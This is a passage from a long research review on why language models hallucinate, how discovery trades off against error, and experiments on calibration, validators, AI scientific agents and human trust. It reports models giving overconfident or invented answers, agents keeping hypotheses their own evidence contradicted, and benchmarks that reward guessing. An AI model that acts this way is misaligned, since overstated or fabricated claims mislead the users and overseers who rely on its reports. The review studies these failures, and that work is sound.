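- The training data contain only true statements, and every true statement has some chance of appearing.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

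Error-free data and an unchanging world make the model's task easier, so models should usually hallucinate more under real conditions. Kalai and Vempala concede that this might not always hold. For example, a model might hallucinate less if each of its training documents contained several facts.

The bound depends most on the regularity assumption. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and up to r times as frequent. This multiplies the third term by r. In the example, r = 1,000 would raise that term from 0.03 to 30 percentage points, and the bound would no longer rule out a model that never hallucinates. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that without the assumption about frequencies, the bound also becomes vacuous when the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen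 statements.

Where the assumptions hold, nobody can prove a much higher bound. A program could memorise its training data, repeat a known statement 70% of the time and pick an unseen one at random the other 30%. Kalai and Vempala show that such a program would be almost perfectly calibrated and would hallucinate at most 30% of the time.

Whether the bound matters depends on the kind of fact. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model can learn to compare 572 with 120,523 correctly without having seen that comparison. Titles of books and papers follow no such rule, but most of them appear many times in the training data. Models have often invented references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes one-off details, where errors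 are unavoidable at this stage of training, from recurring patterns such as grammar, where they can be avoided.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They found that monofacts and miscalibration largely govern hallucination, but the strength of each effect varies considerably with the model and the data, so nobody can use the bound to predict a model's error rate. They also point out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown. Developers can count the monofacts in their training data, but they can't calculate miscalibration in a new domain.

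### Generating and judging

The 2025 paper extends the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

It derives this from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. Take an equal mixture of true statements from real text and randomly chosen false ones. Use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

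rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

with corrections for calibration error and for the ratio of true to false statements. A calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the mixture will produce false statements at least about 20% of the time. Birthdays are a hard case because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and no pattern to separate them.

A system can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. For example, a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would also never discover anything.

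### Why the bound leaves no room for discovery

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. Discoveries and hallucinations therefore both come from the unseen statements. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and false ones outnumber true ones by perhaps a million to one, so each has about a one in a million chance of being true. A model can therefore expect no more than about one discovery per million attempts, however it chooses among them.

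This doesn't prove that language models can't make discoveries, because it depends on regularity, the assumption that the data make no unseen statement more likely to be true than another. That is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but not for chemistry, where someone who knows of sodium chloride, sodium bromide and potassium chloride has good reason to expect potassium bromide.

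Uzunoglu and colleagues think that many discoveries don't follow from rules the way arithmetic does. Scientists often start from a plausible guess that the evidence supports but doesn't settle. Discoveries that did follow from rules would fall outside the bound.

### The exchange rate

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore replace the regularity assumption by dividing statements into three groups. Observed statements appear in the training data. Candidate statements, which they call the frontier, are unseen, but given the data, each has a probability between a and b of being true. Arbitrary statements are all the rest, and regularity still applies to them, so almost all are false.

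Suppose a model generates a candidate whose chance of being true is p. On average, this adds p discoveries and 1 − p errors. Across everything the model generates from the frontier, the average chance must lie between a and b, so

a/(1 − a) ≤ expected discoveries / expected frontier errors ≤ b/(1 − b)

If a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the ratio of discoveries to errors lies between 0.05/0.95 and 0.20/0.80, or between one discovery per 19 errors and one per 4. Out of 1,000 frontier proposals, between 50 and 200 would be true on average.

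These figures leave out errors from the arbitrary group. If half of the model's 1,000 new statements came from that group, only 500 would be on the frontier, and on average between 25 and 100 would be true. The overall number of errors per discovery would rise to between 9 and 39.

The result applies to any learning method because it concerns what the data support. A better model can avoid arbitrary statements and choose the most promising candidates, but with this evidence it can't do better than one discovery per four errors on average. In a field where b is close to 1, the rate is much better, but most candidates are things scientists would have expected anyway.

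### A ceiling and a floor for discovery

The exchange rate concerns the ratio of discoveries to errors. To bound the number of discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues return to the monofact rate. Let D be the expected share of the model's outputs that are discoveries, and let L be leakage, the share of its unseen statements that come from the arbitrary group. If we leave out terms that become small with enough data and enough false statements per true one, then

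a(1 − L)(M − C) ≤ D ≤ b(M + C)

If M = 30%, C = 5%, a = 0.05, b = 0.20 and L = 50%, the ceiling is 0.20 × 35%, or 7%, and the floor is 0.05 × 0.5 × 25%, or about 0.6%. Out of 1,000 outputs, between about 6 and 70 would be discoveries. If the model generated only arbitrary statements, the floor would be zero, as in Kalai and Vempala's setting.

Both bounds rise with the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala treated monofacts as a source of error, but here they also indicate how much remains to be discovered.

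The proof also assumes that the model never gives a frontier candidate about the same probability as a statement from its training data. This is a strong assumption, since a good model might well rate a promising new compound about as likely as an obscure known one. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that a and b are hard to estimate in practice. The bounds describe how discovery depends on the data, but they can't yet be used to forecast how many discoveries a model will make in a given field.

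### Experiments on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether discoveries increase with the monofact rate. They trained two openly available language models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to name a material from a description. The description gave the material's elements, some of its properties, and the positions of its atoms, but not which element was at each position. One training description listed boron, cerium and magnesium, and the answer was CeMg₆B.

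The training materials came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database. The test materials first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples, varying the share of monofacts from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They then trained the models further on 4,000 examples with written-out reasoning. A model succeeded only if it gave the exact formula.

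With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the following share of the test materials:

| Description | No monofacts | 50% monofacts | 100% monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With atomic positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without atomic positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The atomic positions helped a great deal, and a chemist looking for an unknown material wouldn't normally have them. But they don't explain the effect of monofacts, which raised success by a similar amount without the positions. Most of that increase came between 50% and 100% monofacts.

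The second task was to find a single change to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would alter its activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. Here the researchers counted a sequence as a monofact if no other training example overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. Success again rose with the monofact rate for both models.

A training set with more monofacts also tends to be more varied, which might have explained the results. To check, the researchers always drew 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations of elements and changed only how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still increased as more combinations appeared once. When the researchers trained a model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration got worse at high monofact rates and the benefit disappeared, as the theory predicts. Training on DNA alone didn't produce a general ability to discover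 materials.

The experiments don't match the theorems exactly. The theorems count statements that appear once, but the materials experiment counted combinations of elements that appear once. A training set in which every combination appears more than once could still contain many formulas that appear only once. The results show that training on many rarely repeated combinations helps, but they support the theorems less strongly than a direct test would.

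The link between discovery and error also depended on which materials were used for testing. On unseen materials from the 2024 snapshot, more monofacts led to more discoveries and more hallucinations. On the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the model's outputs were new at every monofact rate, and discoveries replaced some of the errors as monofacts increased. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift. By their measure, the mix of elements in the 2025 materials was almost 13 times further from the training data than the mix in the 2024 test materials. The 2025 materials more closely resemble what scientists want to find, but the theorems don't explain the improvement on them because they concern new statements from the same source as the training data.

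### How much a filter helps

Even at the highest monofact rate, all 16 attempts failed for 72% of the test materials. The researchers could identify the successes because they had the answers. A chemist without them would need some way to filter the proposals.

Suppose that 10% of 1,000 proposals are true, and that a checker passes 80% of true proposals and 20% of false ones. It passes 80 of the 100 true proposals, missing 20 discoveries, and also passes 180 of the 900 false ones. Of the 260 that pass, only 80, or about 31%, are true. A user who heard only that the checker was right 80% of the time might expect a much higher share.

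The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all proposals, passed or not, that are true. This checker is four times as likely to pass a true proposal as a false one, so a pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is true by four. A pass from a second checker with the same error rates multiplies the odds by four again if the two checkers are conditionally independent, meaning that among true proposals, and among false ones, an error by one checker doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

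| True before checking | True after one checker | True after two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

If the second checker always agreed with the first, it would add nothing, and the last column would match the middle one. Two language models trained on similar text could almost always agree.

Nobody can measure the base rate of correct whale translations or a checker's error rates, so nobody can say what share of the translations that pass would be correct.

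### Learning to detect errors from true statements alone

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a checker can't work in general if it is trained only on true statements and flags whatever doesn't fit them.

The setup is a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector can look up what is true in each possible world and what the language model would assert. After each statement, it guesses whether the model ever asserts anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, however long that takes.

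Suppose a model outputs the claim that whales have a coda for every whole number. The claim may be true, or whales may count only up to some limit, which could be any number. If biologists keep confirming only the coda for one, the detector must eventually label the claim false, because whales may count no further. If the biologists then confirm the coda for two and keep observing only the first two, the detector must eventually label the claim false at this stage too, and the same happens at three, four and so on. If this continues through every number, the claim is true, but the detector has labeled it false infinitely often and never settles on the correct answer.

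Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out from true statements alone which world is the actual one. This problem has been well known since the 1960s, and it can be solved only under conditions that few collections of worlds satisfy. One collection that does satisfy them consists of worlds in which the true statements are the multiples of a single number. The smallest of these multiples must eventually appear on the learner's list, and it identifies the world. Karbasi and colleagues offer this collection as a case where detection is impossible. Their theorem still holds, but the example shows that knowing enough about how the possible worlds are structured can make detection possible.

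Labelled errors make it possible to detect hallucination for every countable collection of worlds. The detector receives every possible statement with a label saying whether it is true, and checks whether the model would assert any of the ones labelled false. It declares that the model doesn't hallucinate until it finds such a statement, and from then on declares that the model does. This works because any falsehood the model asserts eventually appears on the list.

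But labelling errors requires ground truth. Chemists can supply some labels by recording failed experiments, which makes those failures valuable for training a detector. Whale researchers can't label any translation as wrong with the same confidence. The theorem also sets no limit on how long detection takes, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are mistaken. The theorem concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches most errors in practice.

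### Grading that rewards guessing

Later stages of training can reduce hallucination, partly by teaching models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage that answer. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

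One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, deducts four points per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.5 points by guessing, so it should abstain.

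Taking errors into account can change which system ranks first. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first until the researchers factored in hallucinated claims. It then lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 and rose from fifth to first.

This kind of grading needs an answer key, so developers can use it only on settled questions. It could also discourage discovery. If candidate discoveries at the frontier have between a 5% and a 20% chance of being true, a model that answers only when its confidence is at least 50% will never mention one. A model can avoid this conflict by offering the candidate as a conjecture with a stated probability. If it gives a new compound a 10% chance of existing and the compound does not exist, it hasn't made a false claim. Users can rely on such probabilities only if they are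 calibrated in the ordinary sense, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Models that use tools or run experiments

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to a model after the first stage of training, when it generates text without outside help. It doesn't set a minimum error rate for a system that can search a database, run code or order a laboratory test. Kalai and colleagues caution that search doesn't prevent all errors, because it can fail to find an answer, and ordinary grading then still rewards a guess.

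The exchange rate also holds only for a fixed body of evidence. An experiment adds evidence, which can move a candidate's chance of being true far above b or far below a. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 proposed compounds are real, and that a laboratory test passes 99% of the real ones and 1% of the others. It passes 99 real compounds and 9 false ones, so about 92% of the compounds the system reports are real. The model still made nine errors for every discovery, but the test caught most of them before they were reported.

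Mathematics is an even better case because a sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof. A system could fail a million times before finding a valid proof and still report nothing false. The amount of computing these attempts take then matters more than the model's error rate.

A whale translator is in a much worse position, and the theorems don't establish how much worse. If the training data contain no confirmed translations, there are no monofacts of that kind to count, so Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no minimum error rate. Nobody knows what a and b would be for a proposed translation either. A search engine wouldn't help much, because there is no record of what codas mean.

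## Experiments on whether models know when they are wrong

A chemist who asks a model for new compounds would like to know which suggestions to doubt. To find out whether models can indicate this, experimenters ask them questions and withhold the answers, so the models work under the same conditions as they would in a new domain. The experimenters record each reply along with anything that might reveal an error, such as the model's stated confidence, its judgment when asked to check the reply, or the reasoning it wrote before answering. Then they compare this record with the right answers.

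### Confidence on expert-level questions

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The team also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models struggled to stay calibrated on them.

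Later experimenters used much harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The usual way to score the result is to sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute

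calibration error = √( Σ (n_b/N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

where group b contains n_b of the N answers. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. A model that was right 3% of the time and always stated a confidence of 92% would score 89%.

| Model | Answers right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
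| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

GPT-5 did best on both measures, but its confidence was still far above its accuracy. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

Some of this overconfidence comes from how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each proposed question on several models, including GPT-4o and o1, and rejected it if the models could answer it. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence would get about 900 right, but on a test made up only of the questions it missed, it would show 90% confidence and zero accuracy. The scores of GPT-4o and o1 are therefore weak evidence of their calibration on ordinary questions. The organisers didn't use GPT-5 to filter questions, so its score is better evidence, although different models often miss the same questions.

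This selection is also a distribution shift, similar to the one scientists face. Open questions are usually ones that people have tried and failed to answer, just as the models failed to answer the exam questions. A model calibrated on ordinary questions will be overconfident on such a selection unless it can tell that the questions are unusually hard, which the models in the table mostly could not do.

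### Errors in the answer key

These scores are valid only if the exam's answers are right. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published literature, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

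The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, defend a lower figure. They had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, and they estimate from these audits that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. The organisers also point out that some contributors based questions on their own experiments, which an outside reviewer wouldn't find in the literature. That is a reasonable defence, but it means almost nobody except the contributor can check the answers to those questions.

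Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many of the repairs concerned notation or the accompanying explanation, but some fixed serious errors. One chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam. On questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

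A faulty answer key can make a good model look overconfident. If a model answers 100 questions correctly with complete confidence, and the key is wrong on 15 of them, the experimenters will record an accuracy of 85%. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions and answers, so faulty keys probably cause some of the apparent overconfidence. They are unlikely to cause most of it, since a gain of 10 points in accuracy would close only a small part of a gap like GPT-5's.

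Chemistry and biology have textbooks and laboratories to check answers against, and the specialists who wrote these questions believed they knew the answers. Even so, finding the errors took several audits, and more than a quarter of the exam remains undecided.

### Questions that nobody has answered

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no answer key in *UQ*. They started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers, which left 33,916. Language models and then human reviewers cut these to 500, on subjects from mathematics to mythology.

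Validators check the answers by using language models to rule out wrong ones without knowing the right one. The main validator has three stages. A model first works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real question. It then looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage includes three judgements, and one negative judgement is enough to reject the answer.

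Measuring how well a validator works does require known answers, so Nie and colleagues tested theirs on Humanity's Last Exam. The most precise one ran the three stages with two different models and accepted an answer only if both did. Its published scores imply these counts for 500 answers:

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (65) | 16 | 49 |
| Wrong answers (435) | 24 | 411 |

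Only 40% of the answers the validator passed were right, and it rejected three quarters of all the right answers. Its verdicts were correct 85% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected every answer (87%). The validator is still useful to a human reviewer, who has 40 answers to read instead of 500 and finds right ones among them three times as often.

The best model's answers to the unsolved questions passed the three-stage validator 15% of the time. Across all models, answers to 144 questions passed. Human experts checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator had missed.

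About 11% of the questions that passed and that people checked had a right answer. On the exam, the same three stages, run with OpenAI's o3, had achieved 31%. The drop could be due to fewer answers being right in the first place. If the validator's error rates were the same as before, about 4% of the answers to unsolved questions would have been right before any checking, compared with 13% on the exam. But the validator may also be worse at spotting errors on unfamiliar questions. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

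The models in this experiment date from 2025, and AI has since solved far harder problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. The ten correct answers are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. The validator results are more relevant to new domains. Weak validators could not even rank models reliably, and four of the five models tested came first according to at least one validator.

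### How AI agents treat evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined the work AI agents do before reaching an answer, whereas stated confidence and validators' verdicts concern finished answers. An agent is a model that chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results in a repeated cycle, which is run by software called a scaffold. They ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) with two common scaffolds more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains.

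In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution. It could add reagents, heat the solution, test its acidity or hold a sample in a flame, and a simulator calculated what a chemist would see. The sample was limited, so the agent had to choose tests that would distinguish between the remaining candidates. In another task, it had to work out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. Other tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly required following a known procedure.

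The best agents scored nearly perfectly on the simulation tasks when the instructions were detailed. Even the best agents scored below 60% on the hardest versions of identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

To score the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of runs (for example, as a hypothesis, a test, evidence or a change of belief) and mark which steps depended on which. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 95.7% of the time on 25 of these runs. The researchers then counted how many runs contained certain patterns.

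| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent changed a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The first figure is less damning than it looks because agents left evidence unused most often, in 82% of runs, on the procedural tasks, which include the ones they did best. An agent following a set procedure can ignore many readings without harm. It is more worrying that the agents reasoned in much the same way when they had to identify an unknown substance, where ignoring a reading can lead to the wrong answer. On such tasks, they left evidence unused in 60% of runs and hypotheses untested in 63%.

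The researchers also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. On ion identification and similar tasks, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. The models' internal confidence reflected little of this difference. On average, gpt-oss-120b gave its preferred next fragment of text a probability of about 82% in the first group of tasks and 76% in the second.

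Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix these faults. In their statistical model, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the AI model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. But they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, neither built to make an agent use its evidence.

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) first sorted the failures of an ordinary agent on two sets of tasks. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent had recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. They built a scaffold that stores every hypothesis in a tree and records whether each experiment supports it, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it. They tested the scaffold with three models on tasks such as discovering an altered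 law of gravity, and it outperformed the other scaffolds with all three. In the best cases, accuracy was about a fifth higher than with the strongest rival. Agents also made fewer unsupported claims and more often gave up beliefs that their evidence contradicted. Some of the faults that Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to the models can therefore be reduced without retraining, at least where the agent can run experiments that return true results.

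### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also reach a correct result from its evidence and then explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this with a simulated light detector buried in ice. Passing muons and electrons produce photons, and the agent had to find out whether the photons' arrival times reveal which particle produced them.

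One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive almost immediately after the first:

early share = (photons within 1 nanosecond of the first) / (all photons)

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the detector receives a sharp burst from one short piece of its track. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. At a distance of 10 metres, the share of light arriving early averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

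Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem 20 times under four sets of instructions. He counted a run as a failure of explanation if the result held up but the agent's own data contradicted its explanation, or if the agent claimed a pattern was general after testing only one or two distances.

| Instructions | Right result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|
| The research question alone | 3 of 5 |
| A five-step procedure with fixed distances | 0 of 5 |
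| The early share and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 |
| Background information with a false claim in it | 1 of 5 |

In all three failures in the first row, the agent measured the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of an event's total duration. At 10 metres this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated the particles well. The agents explained that an electron's compact shower produces a sharper initial burst, which is the opposite of the truth. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons as muon events, and a few late ones stretched the total duration so much that nearly all the others fell into its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only a few photons, the share was 51% for both. Someone who tested the measure only at 10 metres would have seen it work and had no reason to question the explanation.

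Two Gemini models from Google failed in a similar way in three of eight further runs. One predicted that arrival times would always be more spread out for electrons than for muons, but its own results at 20 and 25 metres showed the opposite.

The same experiments also had encouraging results. All five Claude agents that received the early share calculated it correctly and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres. The last set of instructions included the false claim that electrons have the larger early share. All five agents that read it measured the early share, found the opposite and said so. However, one of them then preferred a different measure and defended it by saying that muon light is spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73. Eulig concludes that such agents are reliable tools for carrying out a specified analysis but not yet reliable scientific co-authors.

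Eulig proposes a simple check. A person uses the agent's explanation to predict which particle should score higher at a distance the agent didn't use to support its claim, then compares the prediction with data from that distance. This check exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. Calculating the early share exposed the other three, but only someone who already knew it was a good measure would have thought to calculate it. He designed both checks after seeing the failures, so their success on these seven doesn't show how many new ones they would catch. A wrong explanation can also yield a correct prediction and pass.

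The sample is small, and Eulig classified the runs himself, so the experiment shows that this failure happens but not how often. The first check is promising for new domains because nobody has to know the right explanation to use it, though it does require trustworthy data from new conditions. A chemist can often get such data from another experiment, but a whale researcher has no recordings with known meanings.

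### Asking a model to check its own work

Having the model review its own answer would be the simplest remedy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Nie and colleagues asked a validator either for five separate judgements or to reconsider one judgement repeatedly, and accepted an answer only if every verdict was positive. Reconsideration raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 16% to 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 26% to 29% for o3, but left it at about 15% for o3-mini. When they extended o3's three-stage validator from three repetitions to five, however, the share fell from 31% to 26%, and the validator also rejected more of the right answers.

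With simple instructions, models also overestimated how often their own answers were right, and OpenAI's models overrated each other's answers. The full three-stage validator removed most of this bias.

In Eulig's five-step procedure, agents had to ask what could be wrong with their conclusions. None of the five Claude agents that followed it gave a wrong explanation, compared with three of the five that received only the question. But the procedure also made them take measurements at 25 metres, where the misleading pattern disappears, so the extra data may have helped more than the self-criticism. Both Gemini models followed the same procedure and still gave wrong explanations.

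Yu and colleagues' scaffold also ends with a self-review, and their tests suggest that this review contributes to the improvement. However, the agent in that review compares its hypothesis with recorded experimental results, and it can run more experiments if it has budget left. Those results come from outside the model and can contradict its hypothesis. A model that only rereads its own argument has no such source of correction and may again approve an argument that is coherent but wrong.

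How much an agent can learn from outside feedback depends on the field. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a proof checker accepts a proof or identifies the error within seconds. An attempt to make a new material can take months, and the result still needs interpretation. A second model could criticize the work much faster, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

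### From known answers to unknown ones

Experimenters sometimes give a model the right answer and ask it to check someone else's reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) investigated how much a checker's success depends on having the answer. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step.

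Eight models then looked for errors. Each model's score was the average of the share of faulty solutions it flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it. Having the answer helped them flag solutions that reached a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step.

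A further test with seven of the models suggested that much of their apparent skill at checking physics was skill at comparing two answers. The researchers gave these checkers a false answer and described it as correct. When it matched the wrong answer in a faulty solution, the checkers flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged 58 points more of the sound solutions. In 83% of these new cases, they blamed an intermediate step that was correct.

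An error in the answer key would mislead a checker in the same way. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reasoning was even harder to check than the answers. When the physicists and a separate panel of AI models both found an error in a solution, they named the same first false step only about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, and in doing so decided most of the labels for the 24 solutions with a hidden error, so the finding about that group is less certain than the others.

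In a new domain, nobody can give the checker the correct answer, so the lower score of 0.637 is the relevant one. Like every score in these experiments, it comes from questions with known answers. Applying it to an open question means assuming that models make similar errors there and that those errors are about as easy to detect.

Nie and colleagues tested part of this assumption by running their validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that already had answers. The validators did about as well as they had on the exam. But somebody had been able to solve those questions, and the ones that remain open may be different. Nobody can measure how often a validator errs on open questions until someone solves them.

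## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether users can spot a model's wrong answers by showing people AI answers and asking how much they believe them. Most participants don't know the right answers, so they have to rely on other cues, such as how fluent, detailed and professional-looking an answer is, how confident it sounds, and whether it agrees with what they already believe or hope. These cues may be useful when a person wrote the answer, because a long, orderly explanation usually takes some knowledge to write, but a language model can write one as easily for a false answer as for a true one.

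### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared 301 people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. The models answered trivia questions and multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it computed. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Few of them had the specialist knowledge to answer the exam questions alone.

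One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from their explanations. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

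In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some replies gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People trusted longer replies more, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

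The wording of the confidence statement had a strong effect, which suggested that matching it to the model's internal confidence might help readers. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the two happened to match, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model's confidence was low. In these cases readers were noticeably better at judging the answers. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

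The three models are now obsolete, but the finding about length concerns their readers, who have probably changed less. The remedy is harder to apply in a new domain because it works only if the model's internal confidence reflects whether its answers there are correct. The confidence of a model that translates whale calls might reflect only how natural its English sounds. Matching the wording to that confidence would then lead readers to trust the most natural translations most, whether or not they were correct.

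### Arguments for and against an answer

Developers often show users the model's reasoning so that they can judge the answer for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation, and gave them problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answer. The published scores imply these rates:

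| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
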